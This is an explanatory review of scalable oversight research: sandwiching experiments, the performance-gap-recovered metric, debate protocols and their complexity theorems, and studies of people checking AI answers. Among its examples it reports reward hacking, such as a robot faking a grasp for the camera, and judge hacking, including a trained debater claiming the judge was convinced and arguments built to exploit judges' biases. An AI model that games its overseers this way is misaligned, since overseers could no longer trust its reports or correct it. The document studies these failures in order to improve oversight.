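# Evidence of progress on supervising AI systems more capable than their overseers

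## The problem of checking work you could not do, and how it is studied

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to keep supervision accurate when an AI system is more capable than its overseer, the person or model whose judgments train or check it. As *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts, Amodei and colleagues defined the term in 2016 as the problem of making good use of a limited amount of human oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used it to mean supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Hiring more raters can help when there is too little oversight, but it does little when the raters don't understand the work, which is the harder problem. The proposed remedies are still mostly experimental,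 and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

### Training on ratings

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. This gives it a great deal of knowledge, but it still follows instructions poorly. Developers then train it further on ratings of its behaviour, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which strengthens behaviour that human raters score highly and weakens behaviour they score poorly.

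OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version, built with the AI company DeepMind, that taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The robot began by moving at random. From time to time, a person watched two short clips of its behaviour and picked the one closer to a backflip. The software fitted a reward function, a rule for scoring behaviour, to those choices, and reinforcement learning adjusted the robot's movements to raise the score. The person then compared more pairs of clips, chosen where the software was least certain which was better. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour. A reward function that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a clumsier backflip.

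Chatbot training works in much the same way, but with written replies instead of video clips. People still take part. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI uses human "AI trainers" to help test and improve its results. A model can also do the rating, as in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where an evaluator model scores the replies of the model in training against a written set of principles, or "constitution". This makes it possible to rate far more material.

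*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists two assumptions of RLHF, that raters can recognise good performance and that the reward model, which stands in for the raters during training, faithfully represents their preferences. An AI evaluator would still have to recognise good work, because it takes over the role of rater.

### Where ratings stop working

RLHF relies on people being able to judge work they could not do themselves, just as almost anyone can recognise a backflip though few can do one. In the workshop talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike states the general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. For example, a buyer can choose between smartphones without being able to make one. This advantage has limits. If a language model writes an entire code base, a reviewer will miss many subtle bugs, even though they could confirm a bug once someone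 pointed to the line. Leike expects RLHF to fail because AI can do increasingly difficult tasks, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not rise to match. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a million lines of extremely complicated code, where no human rater could reliably tell whether the code did what the user intended or was safe to run.

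Past that point a rater gives the same score to good work and to work that only looks good. Training then has no tendency to favour the good work, and it will favour the imitation if that is easier to produce. This is a case of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. In one of the 2017 experiments, a robot was supposed to grasp objects while raters watched through a camera. It learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked to the raters like a grasp. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the raters judge depth. The fix was easy because the engineers could tell a real grasp from a false one. Nobody could make a similar fix for work that is beyond everyone's understanding.

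Human ratings become less reliable well before that. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, write that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement", and that the human is fast becoming the weak link as outputs grow longer and more complex. They asked groups of three raters 3,957 questions from safety-related tasks, such as spotting deception or an unsafe plan. Without AI help, the groups' most common answer was right 62.5% of the time. The researchers deliberately chose tasks that leave room for error, so the figure doesn't estimate how often ratings go wrong in general. It does show that a vote among three people is often wrong on some of the judgments oversight needs.

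AI raters also have weaknesses. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports an experiment at Meta in which researchers removed a section, such as the abstract, from published computer science papers and compared a model-written version with the original. AI judges picked the model's version between 63.5% and 84.6% of the time. An AI judge using a standard grading rubric scored the model's version higher in every case. These choices are errors only if the expert's text is better, which could be false for any single paper. But a writing model trained on such a judge's ratings would produce more of whatever the judge rates highly.

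Checking work that one could not do is a problem mainly when no simple rule settles the outcome, as with policy reports and research plans. In chess, as Leike points out, one can look at who won, and a program can learn from the result without anyone understanding its strategy.

### Building a gap with known answers

To score a method for overseeing superhuman work, researchers would have to compare its verdicts with the correct ones, which nobody knows. If somebody did, there would be little need for the method. According to Leike, a test task should come from the real world, be too hard for people to evaluate unaided, and have a ground truth, which is a set of known correct answers. A task that meets any two of these conditions tends to fail the third.

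Researchers get around this problem by studying it at a lower level of capability. They pick a task whose answers someone knows, appoint an overseer who does not know them, and hide the answers until scoring. The overseer then faces a real capability gap, a difference in knowledge, skill or access between the overseer and the system, even though other people are better informed than both.

Ajeya Cotra proposed the best-known design of this kind, "sandwiching", in 2021. As Bowman and colleagues describe it, the model is more capable at the task than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts try to make the model perform the task reliably, using any technique they like except getting help from the experts or consulting anything the experts have written. The experts take part only at the end, when they judge how well the non-experts did. Cotra's example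 was testing whether people with no medical training can get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature.

The ban on expert help is essential, since the overseers of a superhuman system will have no expert to consult. It is also hard to follow completely, because researchers who adjust a method after seeing its score are using the ground truth themselves, even if the overseer never sees it. Bowman and colleagues therefore set the eventual goal of a technique that works on the first attempt, without such feedback. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked their results against ground truth many times while improving their methods, though they kept their largest model and about half of their language tasks out of that process.

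Many experiments also replace the experts with a benchmark's answer key, which is cheaper but does not show how well an expert could have supervised the same model. Some experiments still use experts. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts guide a model as it writes software requirements, and an expert evaluates how well the finished document matches what the user wanted. The measure of success is how close non-expert supervision comes to expert supervision.

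Leike prefers another method because sandwiching works only where trustworthy experts exist. Experimenters take a model's real answer to a real question and make a second copy with a deliberate flaw. They show an overseer one of the two at random, with or without AI assistance, and see whether the overseer finds the flaw. They know the right verdict because they planted the flaw themselves. An audience member objected that an overseer might detect signs of tampering rather than the mistake, and Leike agreed that this could be hard to rule out. An AI assistant may be good at recognizing AI-made flaws, and flaws that people plant may be too easy to find.

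Experimenters can create the gap between overseer and AI system in several ways. Many debate experiments, in which two AI systems argue for different answers before a less capable judge, hide a text from the judge. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this work, describes the usual form, in which the question concerns a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not read. Someone who has read the story plays the expert, and the debaters can show the judge verified quotations. This method does not reproduce a difference in ability, since the judge would understand the story if they read it. A single quotation may also settle the question.

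Testing overseers who lack expertise comes closer to the real problem. Bowman and colleagues used exam questions, many on specialised subjects that most people do not know. This design leaves out questions that experts get wrong and questions on which there are no experts.

Experimenters can also limit the overseer's time. The same researchers gave people five minutes to answer questions on a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Proofs about debate similarly assume a judge who can carry out far fewer steps of computation than the debaters. Time limits don't test oversight of problems that the overseer could not understand even with unlimited time.

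Finally, a smaller model can take the overseer's place, as when Burns and colleagues trained strong models on a weak model's labels. These experiments run quickly because they need no human participants, and the capability gap between overseer and model can be very wide. However, they do not reproduce human errors, which a future system may learn to copy because it will predict human behaviour well. Present strong models may not predict a small model's errors as well. The strong models' pretraining data also included plenty of human-level work, and it may be easier to draw out a human-level ability than one that no human has ever shown.

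All four designs favour questions with definite answers, but much of the work that people would most like to delegate has no definite answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers "fuzzy" research tasks, where the quality of the result is a matter of judgment, and says it is unclear whether existing oversight proposals work for them. Breaking such a task into parts leaves parts that still need judgment, and existing methods cannot recombine them when the answers are uncertain and depend on one another.

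### How much of the gap a method closes

Accuracy alone can mislead, because 70% means one thing on a task where the overseer starts at 50% and another where the overseer starts at 68%. Burns and colleagues introduced a measure that takes the starting point into account, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In their experiments, the floor is the weak supervisor's accuracy, the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on true labels, and the result is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak supervisor's labels. If the floor is 60%, the ceiling 80% and the result 70%, the method closed 10 points of a 20-point gap, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with true labels. The PGR is negative if the result is below the floor.

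The PGR depends heavily on the choice of floor. With the result still at 70% and the ceiling at 80%, using random guessing between two options (50%) as the floor raises the PGR to 0.67. If the strong model already scored 68% with a simple prompt and no training, using that score as the floor would lower the PGR to 0.17 for the same trained model. The PGR also differs from the share of errors removed. In the first example the PGR was 0.5, but the error rate fell from 40% to 30%, a reduction of a quarter. When the floor and ceiling are close together, small chance differences can change the PGR greatly, so it is safest to read it alongside the three accuracies used to calculate it. Nobody can calculate a PGR on truly superhuman tasks, because there is no ceiling without true labels.

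### Three questions to put to a result

A supervision method should be compared with a plain baseline, because a judge who does better after a debate than before it may have gained only from seeing some relevant quotations. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. *Empirical Progress on Debate* treats consultancy as the stand-in for ordinary RLHF. The system argues for the right answer half of the time, so a judge who simply believes it scores 50%. Any rival method looks good against such a judge, so one baseline is seldom enough. When people and an AI system judge together, the baseline should be whichever of them does better alone. Shi and colleagues tried 260 set-ups for choosing between a human answer and an AI answer. Even with the best selection rule for each set-up, picked after the fact, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that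 of the better single source.

Most experiments measure the overseer's accuracy on a fixed set of answers or arguments, which does not show whether the method holds when a model is trained against it. Training is a harsher test because it rewards whatever the overseer approves of, including what it approves by mistake. Winning approval through a judge's errors rather than through better answers is called judge hacking, a form of reward hacking. *Empirical Progress on Debate* names a gap in the evidence between raising the supervisor's accuracy, which researchers can do, and training models that are themselves more accurate, which is the aim. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) observes that public leaderboards rarely test whether a training judge agrees with an independent evaluator, so reward can rise during training without any new evidence of general capability.

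The hope behind sandwiching is that if a method lifts non-experts to the level of experts, it would also let experts reliably supervise work beyond any human's ability. This assumes that the method works as well at higher levels of capability, which an experiment with a single overseer and a single system cannot test. Experiments across several capability gaps can at least show whether oversight becomes more or less reliable as the gap widens. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites 2025 work by Engels and colleagues that treats the probability of successful oversight as a function of this gap. It would be encouraging if that probability did not fall at wider gaps, and a warning if it did, but no experiment can measure it beyond the tasks that have known answers.

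## What has been proved about weak judges of strong systems

Experiments need tasks with known answers, but a proof can cover a capability gap of any size if its assumptions hold. Researchers have therefore used computational complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, to work out what a limited judge can learn from far more powerful systems. Most of their results are about debate.

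### Checking an answer and producing one

Complexity theory makes precise the idea that evaluation is easier than generation. Suppose a university must fit 400 exams into 20 time slots so that no student has two exams at once. Finding such a timetable may take an enormous search, but checking a finished one only means going through the students and looking for clashes. This check takes "polynomial time", meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. The class NP contains those where a "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, such as a timetable showing that the exams can be scheduled without clashes.

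*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares NP to training by reinforcement learning, in which the rater only has to recognise a good answer. The rater can't do this when there is no short evidence that the answer is good. A single clash-free timetable proves that one exists, but nothing so simple proves that none exists. Likewise, someone told that Alaska is the best place for a holiday can't judge from that answer alone whether another place would be better.

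### Debate between perfect players

As a remedy, Irving and colleagues proposed adding a second system that gains by pointing out flaws in the first one's answer. The two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and the game is zero-sum. In the holiday example, the first system answers Alaska and the second answers Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full comparison of destinations. The debate follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments, but if both systems are strong enough, the result is evidence about the whole tree.

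To prove results about this game, the paper replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H. With one system and a question q, the answer is "yes" if there is a statement x that H accepts, written ∃x H(q, x), which is the form of a problem in NP. With an opponent, the answer is "yes" if there is an opening statement x that H accepts whatever the reply y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula and lets the judge decide harder problems.

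When the number of turns in a debate can grow polynomially with the size of the question, every problem in the class PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play leads to the right answer. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, even if it needs exponential time, such as perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns. The proof is short because complexity theorists already knew that every PSPACE problem can be written as a formula of this alternating kind.

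One of the paper's examples is counting prime numbers, and a small version shows how the judge can do so little work. The question is how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but the first system, Alice, claims seven. Alice must then split the range in half and give a count for each half, and the two counts must add up to seven. The second system, Bob, picks which half to examine next.

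| Range | Alice's count | Alice's split | True counts | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 0 and 1 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 0 and 0 | 9 |

The judge now has to check only whether 9 is prime. It is 3 × 3, so Bob wins. Two true counts cannot add up to a false total, so each split of a false count leaves at least one false half for Bob to pick. If Alice had said six and split the ranges truthfully, Bob would have ended at a true claim whichever halves he picked. The judge adds a few small numbers and tests one number. For a range of about a million numbers, 20 splits are enough.

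However, Bob had to know which half was wrong, and that takes a great deal of counting when the range is very large. In the theorem, both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They base the case for debate on what they consider an empirical claim, that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

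### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described a situation in which lying is easier, the "obfuscated arguments problem". *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with an example about factoring a number that is the product of two very large primes. A fast test can show that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. Finding the factors may be very hard, and RSA encryption relies on that difficulty. Alice nevertheless claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor.

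Bob knows from the fast test that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which without finding a factor, and he can't find one. If he guesses, he will probably pick a true claim, and the same thing can happen at the next split. The judge then rules for Alice without having made any mistake. Alice wins even though she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

Letting Bob win whenever he says there is a flaw somewhere would not help, because he could then defeat every correct argument in the same way. The problem is not only theoretical, since obfuscation arose naturally in Barnes's earlier experiments, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues. The PSPACE theorem remains true, but it doesn't apply to real debaters, who all have limited computing power.

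### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras gave a first reply in 2023 with "doubly-efficient debate". Instead of the repeated splitting, the debaters must write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to judge any part of it. An honest debater with limited computing power can then always win. However, the method is restricted to problems whose complete argument is short enough to write out. A system that had written a large change to some software, for example, would need to document how and why every piece of the code works.

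In the 2025 protocol, prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, now gives a probability for the answer to each subclaim instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses which subclaim to examine and states whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She earns a reward proportional to his error, but only if she has the direction right. The process repeats until it reaches a claim simple enough for a human to judge.

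Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 10% chance of being false. His estimates imply that the main claim fails, since it needs all ten. Alice can gain little by challenging any single estimate, because she will probably pick a true subclaim, where Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. Alice, who built the argument, now has the burden of finding an error.

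Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees for this protocol:

- **Completeness.** If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is "stable", she can secure a certain minimum average payoff, however powerful Bob is.
- **Soundness.** For any strategy of Alice's, there is a strategy for Bob that holds her average payoff to about that minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Bob needs somewhat more computing power than Alice, but not vastly more.

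The second guarantee is practical only if each claim splits into a few subclaims. The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims, and this factor is about a billion for ten subclaims.

Stability measures how easily errors in the subclaims can overturn the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing whenever the answer to each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, so a lower ρ means a more robust argument. For example, suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. At least 17 of the 66, about a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is about 4. A mathematical proof with 99 steps is much more fragile because one wrong step invalidates it. A 1-in-99 chance of error at each step can be enough to overturn the conclusion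 every time, so ρ is 99.

An honest Alice can lose with a correct but unstable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish correct unstable arguments from false ones, and rejecting both is safer than accepting both. They also consider it reasonable to distrust an argument that depends on many exact steps when people can judge each step only roughly. For mathematical steps, they suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check. Soundness does not depend on stability, so making a false argument unstable does not help it win. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability using the wrong kind of probability.

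The soundness guarantee still had two weaknesses. It holds on average over many questions, not for each one. It also concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then finds the best response to it. Bob has a winning strategy against each dishonest Alice, but it may be complicated and different for each one.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a protocol that removes both weaknesses for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob then calculates the fractional block sensitivity, which measures how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers and is the same quantity as ρ. If this sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation.

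In the example of the 99 papers, Bob picks at random among the 66 that Alice counts as supporting her. If her main claim is false, at least 17 of them do not support it, so he has a better than one-in-four chance of picking one of those. If Alice had relied on a bare majority of 50 papers, one bad paper would have overturned her conclusion, and Bob could have won by pointing this out. Bob can do all this by understanding the structure of the argument, without working out which papers are bad.

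The debate continues through d levels of splitting until a human judges the last subclaim. If the main claim is false, Alice loses with a probability of at least 1 in ρ^d. With ρ equal to 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, and at that probability the systems would have to repeat the debate about 300 times to have a 99% chance of exposing the falsehood. This is still far less work than checking all 970,299 claims at the bottom of a tree with 99 branches at each split, but one short debate would be far from enough to settle the matter.

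With enough repetition, honesty is a dominant strategy for both players on every individual question, so it is each player's best choice whatever the other does. The paper also proves that the protocol is "instance-optimal", meaning that on any given problem with this structure, no protocol can work with substantially fewer than ρ^d human judgments if it treats human judgment as a black box, using only the verdicts and not how they were reached. Complexity theorists have stronger methods for judges whose code they can inspect, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that those methods would carry over to people.

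### How much the judge must read

Human judges have limited time, so it matters how much of a debate they must read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define "debate query complexity" as the smallest number of bits a judge must read from the question and transcript combined to be sure of the right verdict. They prove that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, this number grows only logarithmically with the size of the question.

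The proof uses cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of the calculation that the judge would otherwise have to perform, and Bob gives the position of one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads that position and checks the step by reading its result and its two inputs. If the calculation has m steps, the judge reads log₂ m bits for the position and three more for the check. When the answer depends on all n bits in a question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, and letting the judge pick bits at random barely lowers this minimum.

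For a question one million bits long, the paper puts the requirement at around 20 queries, close to the theoretical minimum. If the judge's calculation took n³ steps, the same formula would give about 63, which is still very few. But each query reads only a single bit, and a person may have to read much more to understand what that bit means. The proof also again assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the faulty step. The paper leaves open whether the number of queries would still grow only logarithmically if the debaters' computing power were limited. The several hundred repetitions in the example of the 99 papers suggest that judges of real systems would have to do more.

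### When the judge is wrong

These theorems treat the judge's final verdict as correct. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) more realistically models the human judge as giving different answers to the same question with different probabilities. An oversight procedure can handle random errors by repeating the question enough times. Systematic errors are harder to handle because asking again produces the same wrong answer.

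If each judge is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time with three judges and about 97% with seven. If all the judges make the same mistakes, the vote is right 80% of the time however many judges there are. Voudouris and colleagues (2026) predicted that larger juries would not help against shared biases. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a result consistent with this prediction, in which expanding panels of AI judges from three to seven produced no significant change in final accuracy under any voting or discussion rule.

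Voudouris and colleagues also argue that a judge needs to be reliable in the worst case, over all the claims that an adversary could bring the debate to. A judge who is right on 99% of randomly chosen small steps may still not be good enough for the protocols above, because a debater who knows where the judge goes wrong can aim for the remaining 1%. Trained debaters do look for such weaknesses. In an experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one debater began announcing that the judge was convinced.

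People have exploitable weaknesses too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges explained their verdicts in 196 trials where one debater used an argument designed to exploit a cognitive bias. They sided with that debater in 121 of those trials (62%). Judges who relied on physical or other concrete evidence tended to be more accurate, though the sample was small. The kind of claim a debate ends on may therefore matter a great deal, but the theorems require only that it be simple.

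### What the theorems assume and what experiments can test

| Result | Debaters | Judge | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPACE theorem (2018) | Unlimited computing power and optimal play | Reliable on the final step | Anything in PSPACE |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Limited computing power; the honest one can write the full argument | Reliable on any step | Complete argument short enough to write out |
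| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Limited computing power; Alice can answer every subclaim; Bob responds well to her strategy | Reliable on the final subclaim | Stable splits into a few subclaims |
| Instance-optimal protocol (2026) | Limited computing power; Alice can answer every subclaim; Bob can calculate sensitivity | Reliable on the final subclaim and on whether a split is valid | Stable splits |
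| Query complexity (2026) | Unlimited computing power and optimal play | Reliable on one step of a calculation | Anything efficient debate can decide |

The judge's reliability is the easiest of these assumptions to test. Researchers can give people small claims with known answers and count the errors. They should use the claims that a trained debater steers towards, rather than a random sample, to learn about the worst case. They can also check whether a model that answers a question correctly can answer the subclaims, and plant flaws in long arguments to see whether an opponent finds them.

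Stability can be measured when the rule for combining subclaims is explicit, as in a majority vote. Most arguments in ordinary language have no such rule, so someone would first have to decide how much each piece of evidence counts.

Experiments cannot confirm optimal play. They can show that a debater missed a flaw, but if no opponent finds one, a stronger opponent still might. Prover-estimator debate offers a partial check, because the average payoff of Alice, the prover, falls below a known level when she answers many questions wrongly. This works only if Bob, the estimator, plays well and the judge is reliable, since Alice's payoff would also rise against a weak Bob.

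A proof about an equilibrium would not show that training reaches it, even if every assumption in the table held. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study this gap by treating debate as a learning process with repeated rounds. In each round, one system proposes a yes-or-no answer and defends it against another. The systems then see the judge's verdict but never the true answer. The paper proves that on some problems, opposed debaters cannot learn at all, while debaters who cooperate to get informative verdicts learn after a fixed number of mistakes.

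Judging errors also do more damage in debate than in ordinary learning from labels, where a limited number of wrong labels adds roughly as many mistakes. Lechner and colleagues construct debate problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge but at least on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge errs in k rounds. These results show what can happen on specially constructed problems, not what usually happens. Lechner and colleagues also doubt that computing power is the right way to model the gap between people and AI, since an AI system's advantage may lie mostly in facts it has learned about the world.

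Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models with prover-estimator debate. Their models argued about questions on long reading passages, and larger models judged the final claims. Training did not work, as the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover hardly changed. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support.

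Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how models learn, and argue that scale is not the main cause. Their evidence for this is weak. The main experiments used a model with one billion parameters, and the largest model had eight billion, both very small by current standards. The arguments had few levels, and the verdicts that determined the rewards were noisy. The prover barely changed during training, so the results are little evidence of where successful training would lead. The experiment also did not test obfuscation, which would require models that can build coherent arguments several levels deep, with flaws hidden in some of them.

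## Sandwiching studies of people overseeing with an AI assistant

The theorems about debate assume a judge who can reliably settle a small question. Experiments with people began with a simpler setup than debate, in which a person chats with an AI model and then decides what to believe. Bowman and colleagues tested this setup in 2022, in the first trial of Cotra's sandwiching proposal.

### The first experiment

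Bowman and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions with four options each. MMLU, a benchmark drawn largely from practice exams, covers subjects from school level to professional level. QuALITY asks about short stories, and the five-minute limit left participants too little time to read one. The assistant, a chatbot with 52 billion parameters, had access to the story in the QuALITY task but made frequent mistakes in both tasks.

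The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited five people for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the chatbot's help and then a different 100 without it. They could question the chatbot however they liked and reset the conversation to see whether it would repeat an answer. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group's results because those two scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model at its best. Excluding them kept to the sandwiching design, but it removed the people an assistant was least likely to help and left only four people per task.

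| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone (average) | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, voting | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model (average) | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, the average person using the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best score. A vote among the assisted people, weighted by confidence, closed half of the gap between the best score by a person or the model alone and the expert score on MMLU, and about 70% of it on QuALITY. The expert scores are only rough ceilings. The MMLU score is a guess at what a committee of specialists would achieve, and the QuALITY score comes from people who had no time limit.

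The assistant also made people more confident, sometimes wrongly. Average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. The assisted group's vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were right.

Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, a departure from the sandwiching design that let them find out which ways of questioning the model worked. This feedback seems to have made little difference, as accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work. Bowman and colleagues presented the experiment as a proof of concept and did not think it showed that chatting with a model would be enough to oversee more capable ones. The scores are now out of date, since current models are far stronger than the 2022 chatbot and most people would have much less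 to add to the models' answers on exam questions.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

The participants thought it had helped to cross-examine the model by asking for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, and by posing each option as a separate true-or-false question. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* and found little sign that longer questioning helped. On MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. They did best when they sent no messages. The same pattern appeared in a second set of transcripts, from a replication with a stronger model.

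Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may often have answered a question themselves if they knew the answer, and otherwise accepted the model's answer. This strategy can work well. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions, and knows which 40 they are. She guesses on the other 60 and gets 15 right, for a total of 55. A model gets 20 of her 40 questions right and 40 of the other 60, for a total of 60. If she answers her 40 questions herself and accepts the model's answers to the rest, she gets 80 right.

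| | The 40 questions she knows | The other 60 | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Weaker model alone | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Person with the weaker model | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Stronger model alone | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Person with the stronger model | 40 | 50 | 90 |

The pair scores 80, far above either partner alone, even though she never examines the model's answers. She accepts all 20 of its mistakes on the questions she doesn't know. With a stronger model that also knows everything she knows, the pair scores exactly what the model scores alone, and she accepts all ten of its mistakes. If she were wrong about a few of the answers she thought she knew, the pair would score lower than the model.

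The transcripts don't prove that people behaved this way. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the same pattern could appear even if people questioned the model critically. Recchia and colleagues therefore claim only that the strategy may explain some of the gain on MMLU.

It cannot explain the gain on QuALITY, where Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between the length of a conversation and the accuracy of the answer. The participants could not answer from prior knowledge because the stories were new to them. Bowman's participants described asking the model for a quotation that contained the answer, or searching the story for a distinctive word the model had used. This was real checking, and it worked because the evidence was in a text they could understand. They didn't have time to find the right passage on their own, but the model found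 it for them.

### Assisted people who did worse than the model

Recchia and colleagues then tried questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed first, then questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and answered again. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model, when asked directly, got exactly three of each person's four right.

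The first guesses were right 55% of the time. After the conversation, people who had only chatted with the model scored 69%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting all its answers. The other half of the participants, who had first read two arguments by the model, one for each option, scored 73%. This was not significantly different from the model's score, but they also did not improve significantly more than the first group.

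*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, reports that the two-sided arguments did help on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs replication. They also read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model supported the right answer during the chat, so the person had no error to catch. In 40, the person drew contradictions out of the model, pieced together the answer from several of its replies, or both. Looking for contradictions would not help much against a model that is consistently wrong or one that deceives competently.

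The second experiment gave participants more time, more money and internet access. 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. The questions again covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each one, participants estimated how likely each option was to be correct, then read an answer by GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right; its accuracy was 75%. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without chatbots.

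Half of them also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up to check its answer. For example, one question asked which of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" was better. The translations differed by one word, and GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meaning of both words. The suggestions did not help overall. People who received them got 73% of questions right, compared with 74% for people who did not.

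Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and more confident still after their research, even on questions where it was wrong. Their confidence rose less on those questions, which suggests some sensitivity to its errors, but research meant to expose a wrong answer usually made people surer of it. Recchia and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A related tendency is automation bias, which means assuming a machine is right and paying too little attention to evidence against its answer. One participant, whose confidence in a wrong answer had risen, explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

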